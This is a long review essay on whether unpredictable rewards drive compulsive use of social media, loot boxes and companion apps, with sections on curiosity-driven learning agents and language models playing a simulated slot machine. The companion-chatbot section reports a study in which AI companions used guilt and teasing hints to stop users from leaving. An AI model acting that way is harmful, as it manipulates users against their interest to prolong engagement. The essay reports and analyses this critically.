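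Past likes helped to predict when a user would post next, even after controlling for the timing of her earlier posts. But data like these can't establish that likes cause posting, because a user on holiday, for example, may post more often and also have better pictures, and so get more likes.

Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce. This is good evidence that likes affect posting, but the effect is modest given that the average number of likes differed more than threefold between the halves. If likes were the only reason to post, the square-root formula would predict a wait about 80% longer when they were scarce.

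The experiment changed the average number of likes but kept their unpredictability constant. Both ranges contain ten equally likely numbers, so the standard deviation was about 2.9 likes in each half. People's behaviour changed with the average. To show that variable likes keep people posting, an experimenter would have to keep the average constant and change the variability, for example by giving some people exactly ten likes on every post and others either none or twenty. A reward learner who valued every like equally would post at the same rate in both groups, while an error seeker would post faster when the number was uncertain.

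### Experiments on notifications and time limits

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues started from the idea that notifications exploit an attraction to variable rewards. They randomly assigned 237 people to receive notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. People who received three batches a day reported being more attentive and productive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than people who received notifications as usual.

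Fixed delivery times make notifications more predictable, but they also reduce the number of interruptions, and either change could explain the benefit. The participants also knew how their phones were delivering notifications, which may have influenced their answers. A study could separate the effects of predictability and fewer interruptions by giving everyone three batches a day, at fixed hours for some people and at random times for others.

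The people who received no notifications had few of the benefits and reported more anxiety and fear of missing out. Silencing a phone removes its surprises, but the owner still doesn't know whether anyone has written to her. Her uncertainty seems to come from caring about other people, and the notification only marks when she can resolve it.

Some platforms have tried to protect users by hiding the number of likes on a post. Instagram began testing this in 2019 and made it optional in 2021. But the person who posted can still look up her own total, so the change mainly tests the effect of comparison with others. She is as uncertain as before about how her next post will do.

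In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They temporarily paid some participants to use social media less, and let some set limits on their own future screen time. Both measures reduced use, and use stayed lower after the payments ended. The researchers fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

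These people's feeds were presumably just as unpredictable after the payments stopped. If unpredictability alone had kept them using the feeds, they should have gone straight back to their old level of use. One would expect a lasting reduction if their use was a habit, because habits weaken when people stop practising them. Unpredictable rewards could still have helped to form the habit, since the result doesn't show how it began. The 31% figure also depends on the model's assumptions, and includes any use that people would rather have avoided, whatever the reason.

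### Is it addiction?

White and colleagues cite a 2015 review that found that about 10% of social media users show symptoms of addiction. The review defined addiction as a disproportionate concern with social media, and a drive to use it, that impair other parts of life. Other researchers deny that internet addiction exists. Makarewicz, Recław and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reward Processing in Digital Addiction*, point out that psychiatric classification systems do not recognize digital addiction as a separate diagnosis. Makarewicz and colleagues reserve the term for people who continue despite harmful consequences and suffer serious distress or impairment, since someone can use a phone heavily without having lost control over their use.

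The evidence that social media harms well-being is also weaker than its reputation suggests. White and colleagues acknowledge a 2019 study by Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski in which the relationship between social media use and well-being was small, differed between boys and girls, and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Orben's later review found very small effects in general, and both that review and another found that much of the research claiming to show causation was of poor quality. Many studies relied on crude measures such as total screen time, which count an hour spent calling a relative the same as an hour of scrolling.

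A small average effect doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. If social media lowered the well-being of 4% of users by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations. But a small average drop isn't evidence of that pattern, and researchers would have to identify the people affected to show that they exist.

Makarewicz and colleagues propose that digital rewards cause compulsive use because they are both frequent and highly variable. Their best argument is that stable personality traits can't explain why the same person uses one platform compulsively and another normally, or why her behaviour shifts quickly when her notification settings change. But the two platforms may also differ in how many of her friends use them, and Makarewicz and colleagues themselves say that loneliness and the need to belong make online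 rewards more attractive. They present their theory as a framework for future research. Because it combines the frequency of rewards with their variability, evidence for it would not show that unpredictability matters.

Social need is a strong rival explanation because it doesn't assume any fault in the user's learning. Someone whose friends make all their plans in a group chat has a good reason to check it forty times a day. She may dislike checking it and still be right about what she would lose by missing a message. A better estimate of her rewards would not change her behaviour, though she might check less if she persuaded her friends to agree on a time to make plans.

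### Loot boxes

Loot boxes resemble slot machines more closely than feeds do, because the player pays for each attempt and the game draws the contents at random. Suppose a box costs 2 and has a 1% chance of containing the costume a player wants. She will need 100 boxes on average, at a cost of 200. Half of these players will have the costume after 69 boxes, but 37% still won't have it after 100.

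In many games, a player can't exchange a costume from a loot box for money, so she can't come out ahead financially or use a percentage return to judge whether the box is a good buy. That depends on how much she wants the costume.

A player who wants a complete set also gets new items less often as her collection grows. If a game has ten equally likely items, the first box always contains a new one. Once she has five items, half of her boxes will contain duplicates on average, and once she has nine, nine-tenths will. On average, she needs 6.5 boxes to get her first five items and 23 to get the last five. Skinner similarly increased the number of pecks his pigeons had to make for each reward, but here the odds of each item never change. She is making progress towards a goal, unlike a slot-machine player, but she isn't learning anything from it.

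Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers for *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*. People with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Problem severity accounted for about 5% of the variation in loot-box spending, but only about 0.4% of the variation in spending on other in-game items. This difference makes it less likely that problem gamblers simply spend more on everything. But a one-time survey can't show whether loot boxes lead people to gamble or whether gamblers are drawn to loot boxes.

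*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed from a game* (Zendle, 2019) compared the spending of 112 players before and after the makers of *Heroes of the Storm* removed paid loot boxes. Problem gamblers' spending fell relative to that of other players, which suggests that the boxes had been attracting extra money from people who already had a gambling problem. This was a rough experiment with a small sample, and it provides little evidence about whether loot boxes create new problem gamblers. Players also lost one way of buying items, so the loss of surprise may not explain the whole drop.

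To isolate the effect of unpredictability, a company could sell the costume to some players for 200 and offer others boxes that cost 2 and have a one in a hundred chance of containing it. The average price of the costume is the same. The boxes might earn more without exploiting players, since many would pay 2 for a small chance but would never spend 200. The experiment would therefore have to count how many players spent more than they had planned.

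### Companion chatbots

Companion apps, which offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, are only weakly comparable to slot machines. Users send another message to get another reply they can't fully predict, but the reply depends on what they have told the chatbot, and many users presumably want a sympathetic answer more than a surprising one.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that the chatbots often replied with something that made leaving harder. Some replies made the user feel guilty, and others hinted at something she would have to stay to find out. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

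The chatbot's hints are a clear case of a product creating uncertainty to prolong its use, since a plain goodbye would have left the user with no question to resolve. But even 14 times the usual amount may not be much, because people normally write very little after saying goodbye. Making users feel guilty also kept them writing, and guilt has nothing to do with prediction error. The same replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app altogether, so the tactic may reduce use over time even though it prolongs a conversation.

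### What European regulators have found and proposed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services. Jacobs reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, first treated addictive design as such a risk in its case against TikTok. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks of endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations, and that it had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

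That finding is preliminary. The Commission thinks TikTok should phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson calling the findings "categorically false". The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum about $11 billion.

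Later in February, the Commission opened formal proceedings against the online shop Shein, partly over points that reward users for their activity. In July it reached a similar preliminary finding against Meta. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) proposes that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". Meta can inspect the evidence and reply before any final decision. Verfassungsblog's commentary *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the case's legal basis contestable and the finding largely strategic and symbolic.

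The Commission attributes compulsive use to TikTok "constantly" rewarding people with new content, which puts the brain into "autopilot mode". That sounds more like a habit than a gamble, whereas Isola says that people continue because they can't tell when the next reward will come. A less engaging recommender should make people leave sooner if they stay because the posts are good. But if they stay because good posts are rare and unpredictable, making good posts rarer might prolong the search, as rarer wins prolonged play in the Nottingham experiment once the machine had stopped paying. A break in the feed is a safer choice because it gives people an occasion to stop under either explanation, but it has to be hard to ignore. The Commission complains that users can easily dismiss TikTok's existing time-management tools.

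The Commission has also proposed two new laws. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), they are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, concerns minors and would prohibit endless scrolling without stopping points, reward "tricks" and push notifications during sleeping hours, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU plan seeks sweeping restrictions on under-18s’ use of social media*. Companies would have to show that their services are safe by design, and an independent auditor would assess their plans, according to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*.

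Companion chatbots would be off by default for minors and could not simulate relationships in ways that create emotional dependency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The Commission is therefore mainly worried about attachment in chatbots and about rewards in feeds and games.

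The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would ban the sale of loot boxes to minors. It is unclear how widely the ban would apply, because that depends on which games the law would treat as being for minors (Petrov, 2026, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*). A leaked earlier draft also required companies to disclose the odds of loot boxes, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Leaked EU proposal targets loot boxes and addictive game design*. With the odds disclosed, the player would know that she needs 100 boxes on average to get her costume, but not what is in the next one. Disclosure should therefore help people who overestimate their chances but do little for those who know the odds and keep buying.

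Adults would get an off switch for features such as endless scrolling. Several members of the European Parliament consider this too weak, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Kathleen Van Brempt objected that a switch in the settings leaves all the responsibility with the user, and her group wants addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly asks for them. Participants in the American experiment cut their use when researchers offered them a way to set limits, so some adults would probably use the switch. But the researchers had put that option in front of them, and someone who opens an app out of habit is unlikely to look for a switch in the settings.

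## Artificial agents rewarded for surprise or for learning

Someone who keeps opening an app may be curious, lonely or just used to it, and researchers can rarely tell which. They can know exactly what rewards an artificial agent, because an engineer has written it down. Theories about gamblers therefore give more precise predictions when applied to agents, and experimenters can test those predictions by changing the reward formula.

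### What each kind of agent should do

An agent that seeks prediction error should stay with any strong source of randomness. People don't usually toss coins all evening, but that may be partly because they get hungry and tired, and an engineer can build an artificial agent that doesn't.

An agent that learns from reward should stop playing a losing slot machine once it has learned the odds, unless its updates are biased or its engineer has added an exploration bonus that outweighs the losses.

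An agent rewarded for learning progress should sample pure noise briefly and leave. But it could stay too long if noise in its measure of progress looks like learning, or if there is always something new and easy to learn. In a guessing task, people who had been told to learn spent more than a third of their guesses on a family of monsters for which the answers were random, so a program with a similar aim might waste time too.

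### A room and a slot machine

The formulas for the two intrinsic rewards differ by one subtraction. With eₙ for the expected squared error on the nth visit to an activity,

error seeker: reward = eₙ

progress seeker: reward = eₙ − eₙ₊₁

Suppose an agent can either visit a room or play the one-in-ten machine for free. Its error in the room is 1 on the first visit and halves with each visit after that. It already knows the machine's odds, so its expected squared error in forecasting a win stays at 0.09 however often it plays.

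| Activity | Error seeker's reward | Progress seeker's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room, 1st visit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Room, 2nd visit | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Room, 3rd visit | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Room, 4th visit | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Room, 5th visit | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Machine, any spin | 0.09 | 0 |

After four visits, the error seeker gets less reward from the room than from the machine, so it moves to the machine and stays there. The progress seeker stays in the room. Its reward there never quite reaches zero, but even a small penalty per visit would eventually make it leave.

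By the time the error seeker leaves, it has learned most of what there is to learn in the room, so it loses little to the trap here. It would lose more if there were another room with a starting error of 0.08, because it would never go in. It would also visit a harder room 240 times if the error there started at 1 and fell by only 1% each visit. A progress seeker choosing between the easy room and the hard one would visit the easy one six times before starting on the hard one.

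The error seeker's choices also depend on the units of its forecast. If it forecasts the machine's payout in credits rather than whether it will win, its expected squared error is 7.29 and it never enters the easy room. The progress seeker's reward from the machine is zero in any units.

If the machine charges its usual price, the agent loses 0.1 per spin on average. An error seeker that adds its squared error to its winnings with a weight β stays only if 0.09β is more than 0.1, so β has to exceed 1.11. (The threshold of 0.21 given earlier was for an agent that measures surprise in bits.)

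### The history of the noisy television

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) described a flaw in his own early design for artificial curiosity, which rewarded an agent whenever its model of the world made a wrong prediction. He had expected the agent to get "bored" with each situation as its predictions improved. In an unpredictable environment, however, the agent would concentrate on the parts that no model can predict and keep receiving rewards without learning anything.

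To solve this, he trained a second network to estimate how reliable the first one's predictions were, and rewarded changes in that estimate. He tested the new agent in a simulated 100-state world that responded to its actions partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The error in predicting the fixed rules fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. This supports rewarding progress, but he didn't compare the agent with one rewarded for prediction errors, so the result doesn't show how badly such an agent would have done.

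Schmidhuber also suggested rewarding the absolute size of the average change in the model's predictions. The averaging has to come before the absolute value. If a model forecasts a 0.1 chance of winning on the one-in-ten machine and has a learning rate of 0.1, a win raises the forecast by 0.09 and a loss lowers it by 0.01. Losses are nine times as common as wins, so the average change is zero and the agent gets no reward. An agent that averaged the absolute changes instead would receive 0.018 per spin forever.

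Rewarding an agent for low prediction error would be no better than rewarding it for high error. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) points out that an agent that always stays in the dark gets perfectly predictable, boring observations, while one in front of a screen of white noise gets unpredictable but equally boring ones. The paper proposes rewarding the agent for getting better at compressing what it has observed.

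Error seeking works well in many settings, though. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games, with no reward except their own prediction error. The agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, losing returns the agent to a familiar, predictable wall, so it learned to keep the ball in play. The researchers suggest that game designers arrange their levels so that new sights usually come with success. In such games, prediction error is a good proxy for progress.

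The researchers did not see noise trap agents in these games, so they built a test for it. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest room of a nine-room maze. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while those also rewarded for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, but after long enough, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The experiment shows that noise can distract an agent rewarded for prediction error, but not that it traps the agent permanently when another reward is available.

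Two of their curiosity-driven agents accidentally produced something like a noisy television while playing Pong. They learned to keep rallies going for so long that the game's software failed and began cycling randomly through background colours. The game also stopped responding to their actions, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have chosen to keep watching the colours.

An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck even when nothing is truly random. The researchers note that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple model or hidden information can also keep its prediction errors high. With a slot machine, for example, the player can't see the internal state of the program.

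### When a reward learner overrates a gamble

Reward learners can have a different problem when they choose among uncertain options. In *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, the agent estimates the value of each action and assumes it will later take whichever looks best. Van Hasselt explains in *Double Q-learning* that this can lead to large overestimates in random environments, because the highest estimate tends to be too high.

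Suppose an agent plays ten copies of the one-in-ten machine 100 times each. Each machine's expected payout is 0.9 per spin, but its average payout over 100 spins has a standard deviation of 0.27. The machine with the highest average will therefore appear to pay about 1.3 per spin, well above the stake of 1. The agent learns equally from wins and losses, so this bias is separate from the effect of unequal learning rates. A gambler who watches a row of machines and picks the one that has paid best makes the same mistake.

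Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, one to choose the option that looks best and the other to estimate its value. If the agent plays each machine another 100 times and values its chosen machine using only the new results, its estimate will average 0.9. Van Hasselt shows that this method sometimes underestimates values instead.

More experience also solves the problem in this simple example. After 10,000 spins on each machine, the best one appears to be worth only about 0.94. But agents often build their estimates on other imperfect estimates, and according to *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025), the resulting overestimates can persist throughout training. A reward learner can therefore overrate a gamble without seeking surprise, although this doesn't show that a trained agent would stay at a slot machine.

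Exploration bonuses can also keep a reward learner playing. Suppose the agent loses an average of 0.1 stakes per spin and receives a bonus of 1/√n stakes for its nth spin. After the 100th spin, the bonus no longer covers the average loss. By then the agent has lost about ten times the stake, which may be a reasonable price for learning the odds. A bonus for raw error never falls in this way. However, counting visits works only if the agent recognizes what it has seen before, and a television that keeps showing new images may look like a new place each time.

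### Rewarding the improvement of a model

Hou and colleagues call their version of a progress seeker Learning Progress Monitoring. It uses one network to predict the next observation and another to predict how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. With ε for the logarithm of the mean squared error, the intrinsic reward is

reward = predicted ε before the update − actual ε after it

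On the one-in-ten machine, an agent that already knows the odds would receive a reward of about +0.44 after each loss and −3.96 after each win, because its forecast is closer to the outcome when it loses. These rewards average zero, so the agent has no reason to keep playing, although it may need many spins to learn this.

The researchers first tested how rewards change as a model sees more data, using images of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a random picture of a digit from 2 to 9. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. An error-based method that subtracts the noise it expects took about 400 steps and for a while gave different rewards for the two, so an agent using it would have favoured the random pictures during that time. A method that rewards observations for differing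 from earlier ones gave higher rewards for the random pictures throughout.

Another test used a simulated car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 combinations and counted how many each agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent could also take an action that froze the car and displayed random numbers.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
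| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement of its model (Learning Progress Monitoring) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from states visited earlier in the episode | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Distance between successive states, sometimes scaled up | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Error in predicting the output of a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
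| Error in predicting what its own actions affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The last row supports the prediction about error seekers, since noise reduced that agent's coverage by 86%. The progress seeker lost the least coverage, but four other agents explored more than it did when there was no noise. With noise, it led the disagreement method by six percentage points, but this lead is uncertain because each method had only five runs and the progress seeker's results varied widely.

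The results in a three-room maze were similar. Over ten runs, the progress seeker visited an average of 1,434 of the 2,176 possible states when one wall displayed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle replaced its view with a random photograph, more than any other agent in both cases. Without noise, an agent rewarded for distance from earlier states visited the most, with an average of 1,276, compared with about 1,269 for the progress seeker.

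The researchers also tested the agents on three Atari games, with and without noise, and the progress seeker scored highest in four of the six versions. In Space Invaders, its score fell by only 3.9% when idling produced random photographs, while the agent that had scored highest in the ordinary version scored nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very hard to find, the progress seeker began scoring within 20 million steps, while an agent rewarded for its error in predicting the output of a fixed random network needed 50 million.

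These experiments show that rewarding progress can protect an agent from noise. The proof that the reward is zero only when the model has learned nothing depends on assumptions about the noise, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to analyse without them. A slot machine's payouts, which are usually nothing and occasionally large, don't fit those assumptions.

### Rewarding disagreement between models

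An agent can also estimate how much it still has to learn, instead of measuring what it has just learned. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) train five models on the same data from different random starting points. The models' predictions differ where the agent has little experience but agree where it has plenty, even about a random event.

Suppose five models initially estimate the chance of winning on the one-in-ten machine at 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15. The variance of these estimates is about 0.0012. After many spins, all five estimates are 0.10 and the variance is zero. An agent rewarded for disagreement between the models should then leave the machine, even though each model's expected squared error on a spin is still 0.09.

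Earlier methods already used disagreement, but they scored each step separately. An agent planning 15 steps ahead could get the full reward for investigating the same uncertain door 15 times, although the first look would have taught it most of what it wanted to know. The new method, Conditional Information Gain, corrects for this:

reward = log(disagreement + estimated noise − disagreement already covered by earlier steps)

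The estimated noise is the same at every step, so it doesn't favour one action over another. It also sets a minimum that the reward approaches when a step repeats an earlier one.

Joseph and colleagues compared the method with six others on twelve tasks, five of which had noise that resembled a slot machine. In two of the maze tasks, for example, the colours of the floor changed at random whenever the agent used the "drop" action, which had no other use. Like a gambler spinning the reels, the agent controlled when the colours changed but not what they changed to. In another task, the agent controlled a four-legged robot and could change the colours of the maze's walls without going anywhere.

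A common way to filter out noise is to have an agent predict only those aspects of the world that its own actions affect, so that it ignores leaves moving in the wind. This doesn't filter out the colours, because the agent's own actions change them, and it wouldn't filter out a slot machine for the same reason.

None of the agents received a reward for completing the tasks. In six tasks, set in simple grid mazes, the researchers counted how often the agents succeeded while exploring. In the other six, where the agents controlled simulated robots, they measured how many of the possible positions, arrangements or sub-tasks the agents covered. In the three noisy grid mazes, five of the seven methods had almost no successes. Only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore, an older method that uses the same five models, kept succeeding. Both methods use disagreement among the models, so the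 protection from noise comes mainly from that. Conditional Information Gain's correction for repeated steps improved exploration further. In a maze of seven connected rooms without noise, it had about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore.

Conditional Information Gain had the best overall score but was not the best on every task. In one maze without noise, an agent rewarded for visiting varied states had about twice as many successes. In a noisy button puzzle, the best method multiplied disagreement by a bonus for novelty within the episode. That method did even better with noise than without it, and the researchers cannot explain why.

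The noisy tasks confirm that randomness they trigger themselves can distract several kinds of curious agent. The tasks are an incomplete model of gambling, because the agent lost only time by changing the colours. The formula with β suggests that such an agent would also give up rewards it already had, but these tasks did not test this.

### Active inference and the wrong model

White and colleagues used active inference to explain why people keep checking their phones. Engineers also build agents on the same theory. These agents choose actions that minimize a quantity called *expected free energy*, which *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) writes as

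expected free energy = −(information gain + utility)

Utility is higher when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. Information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about things it can't see directly. *Scaling active inference* (2019) divides this gain into information about the current hidden state of the world and about the fixed parameters of the agent's model, such as the odds of a slot machine.

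Once an agent knows the odds of the one-in-ten machine, a spin gives it no information about anything else. The result has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and it would have the same amount if the agent knew everything else in its model. The information gain is the difference between these two uncertainties, so it is zero. Only the agent's preferences could then give it a reason to play, and if it values money in proportion to the amount, it should walk away.

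*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) analyses a version of active inference in which the agent prefers observations that are both informative and predictable. Such an agent should avoid the slot machine even if playing were free. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) adds that active-inference agents tend to avoid options that could lead to a large loss, even when the average payoff is neutral. The paper also shows that an ordinary reward learner with a bonus for information can behave identically if an engineer adjusts its rewards, so this caution is not unique to active inference.

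Separating information from noise in this way requires a good model. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) applies active inference to a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, but sometimes do the opposite of what they intended. The agent has to learn how its opponent responds to it. It can distinguish the opponent's strategy from accidents partly because it starts with a model of how the accidents occur. Someone playing an unfamiliar slot machine has no such model of its noise.

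Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a multi-line slot machine has a hot state, in which it pays something on 60% of spins, and a cold one, in which it pays on 35%. If the agent thinks both states are equally likely, it expects to gain about 0.046 bits of information about the state from the next spin, even though there is no state to learn about.

If the agent believes that a machine never changes state, it will eventually become confident about which state the machine is in, and the expected information gain will shrink towards zero. If it instead believes that the state has a 5% chance of switching before every spin, it can never be more than 95% sure of the current state, and the expected gain stays above 0.008 bits per spin. An agent that valued information enough would keep playing for ever, because its model would lead it to mistake ordinary noise for information. This is a prediction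 from the formula, not an experimental result, but it would be easy to simulate.

Peters has proposed that slot machines give gamblers the same false belief. That belief could keep an agent playing even if it cared only about information and knew it would lose money.

### How progress can still mislead

A progress seeker with an accurate model can still be misled by noisy estimates, especially if it compares many activities. When an agent estimates its progress on the one-in-ten machine from two windows of 20 spins, chance alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of 0.076. If the agent does this on ten machines, its highest estimate of progress will average about 0.12. That is almost as much as the progress available in the learnable room on the third visit and nearly twice as much as on the fourth. The agent would therefore often leave the room for whichever machine had recently looked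 best.

This is the same problem that causes Q-learning to overestimate values, so a similar solution should help. The agent could use one set of results to choose the most promising machine and a fresh set to measure its progress there. Longer windows would also reduce the noise, but the agent would take longer to notice when it had stopped learning.

Forgetting causes a different kind of false progress. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies four ingredients of computational curiosity: a predictive model, updates to the model as the agent acts, a reward for the model's improvement, and actions chosen for that reward. But a neural network can lose old knowledge as it learns. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, and learning about one makes it forget the other completely. Its error starts at 1 on every visit and falls to 0.5, so it receives a reward of 0.5 each time, although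 it never knows more than it did after its first visit.

In a hypothetical case that follows from the reward formula, an agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error could keep earning reward by moving between two rooms, forgetting one while it relearns the other. Comparing errors only within one activity does not prevent this, because the agent's error in each room does fall during each visit. The agent would have to subtract what it forgets elsewhere, which means repeatedly testing itself on rooms it has left. It could instead be rewarded only for beating its lowest previous error in a room, but on a noisy task one lucky result could set a record that later learning never beats. A simpler precaution is to keep training the model on stored observations from both rooms so that it forgets less.

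Renewable progress is harder to rule out because the agent really is learning. In an example from Schmidhuber (2010), red boxes provide intrinsic reward and blue boxes contain white noise, so the agent only has to learn to open the next unopened red box. This is sensible if every red box contains something worth learning, but if the boxes contain trivia, the agent will keep collecting it until no unopened red boxes remain.

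An agent rewarded for learning progress might not learn any subject thoroughly. If every new room gives a progress reward of 0.5 on the first visit and 0.25 on the second, and there are always more rooms, the agent earns the most by never visiting the same room twice. An engineer who wants the agent to master something has to reward mastery as well, or limit how many rooms it can enter.

An agent rewarded for learning can keep earning reward from random material if the material stays the same after the agent has seen it. The agent cannot predict the digits on a page of random numbers, but it can memorize them after reading the page, so an agent rewarded for reducing its error on each page could go on memorizing new pages indefinitely. An agent rewarded for compression should avoid this problem if it counts the memory it needs to store the digits, because a page of random digits has no shorter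 description. Schmidhuber notes that practical versions of his theory have relied on approximations, so they may not avoid it completely.

The logarithm in Learning Progress Monitoring creates a related problem. Halving the error lowers its logarithm by 0.69, whether the error falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.001 to 0.0005, so the tenth visit to the learnable room would earn as much as the first. In practice, noise or the limits of the model eventually stop the error from falling, and the agent's reward did decline as it explored Montezuma's Revenge. But in a very simple, predictable setting, an agent might spend a long time improving predictions that were already good enough for any purpose.

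### Would a trapped agent feel anything?

If valence is the rate at which prediction error falls, as Van de Cruys proposes, an agent that seeks out errors should feel neither good nor bad on average in front of a noisy television, because its errors are large but not falling. The same is true if feelings depend on whether progress is faster or slower than expected, once the agent has learned to expect no progress.

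Here the agent's feelings don't match its reward. During its four visits to the learnable room, its error fell, so the theory implies that it felt good. But its intrinsic reward also fell, from 1 to 0.125, and it eventually left for a machine where, according to the theory, it would feel nothing in particular. An error seeker would therefore be drawn to something that gave it no pleasure, as some compulsive gamblers appear to be.

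Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, forgetting each one while it relearns the other. If falling error feels good, the agent might feel good indefinitely, because its error falls during every visit. But its error also rises for the room it has left, and if those increases count, the good and bad changes cancel. Proponents of the theory would have to specify whether valence depends on all of an agent's errors or only on those in its current activity.

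These conclusions all assume that the agent can feel something. If a good feeling were nothing more than falling error, a spreadsheet would feel good whenever it fitted a line more closely to some data. Most people would find that hard to accept and could reasonably ask for a further condition. One candidate is a body that has to stay within certain limits to survive, since Van de Cruys thinks the purpose of error reduction is to keep the body within those limits. The agents in these experiments have no such body, so someone who adds this condition has a reason to deny that the agents have feelings, but that reason does not come from anything the agents do.

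The agents' behaviour can't settle the question, because it fits very different interpretations of the reward. Suppose an engineer subtracts 10 from every reward in a task of fixed length. All the rewards may now be negative, but the best actions are the same. An observer who took positive rewards for pleasure and negative ones for pain would have to conclude that the agent now suffered while watching the television it used to enjoy, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Engineers make such changes for purely practical reasons. Joseph and colleagues, for example, rescale the rewards to average about zero during training.

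Persistence is poor evidence of pleasure even in people, since some gamblers continue long after they stop enjoying it. But gamblers can describe how they feel, and researchers can compare their reports with measurements of their brains and bodies. When an artificial agent stays in front of a noisy television, its reward formula explains why, whether or not the agent feels anything.

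## Language models that gamble, and training on random rewards

The curious agents in mazes and video games act to earn a reward. A large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, receives no reward when someone asks it to play a slot machine in a conversation. Its *weights*, the numbers set by its training, stay the same however much it loses. It can react to earlier spins only because the text it reads before each new spin includes a record of them.

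In reinforcement training, a grader rewards the model's answers, and the difference between the actual and expected reward changes the weights. Only this process is driven by reward errors. A model that loses all its money in a conversation may look like a compulsive gambler, but the unpredictable wins in that conversation can't have trained it to gamble, because they didn't change its weights.

### Six models at a slot machine

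Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave language models an imaginary $100 and a slot machine that paid three times the bet on 30% of spins. The machine returned an average of 90 cents per dollar bet, like the one-in-ten machine. Before each spin, the model could bet or stop. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could choose any bet from $5 to $100. The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, covers six models, each of which played 1,600 games with fixed bets and 1,600 with chosen bets.

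| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average rounds, $10 bets | Average rounds, chosen bets | Average loss, chosen bets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $27 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $52 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $60 |
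| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $17 |

Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a player who can bet everything can go broke on the first spin, while one who starts with $100 and bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to go broke. Every model stopped earlier than that on average.

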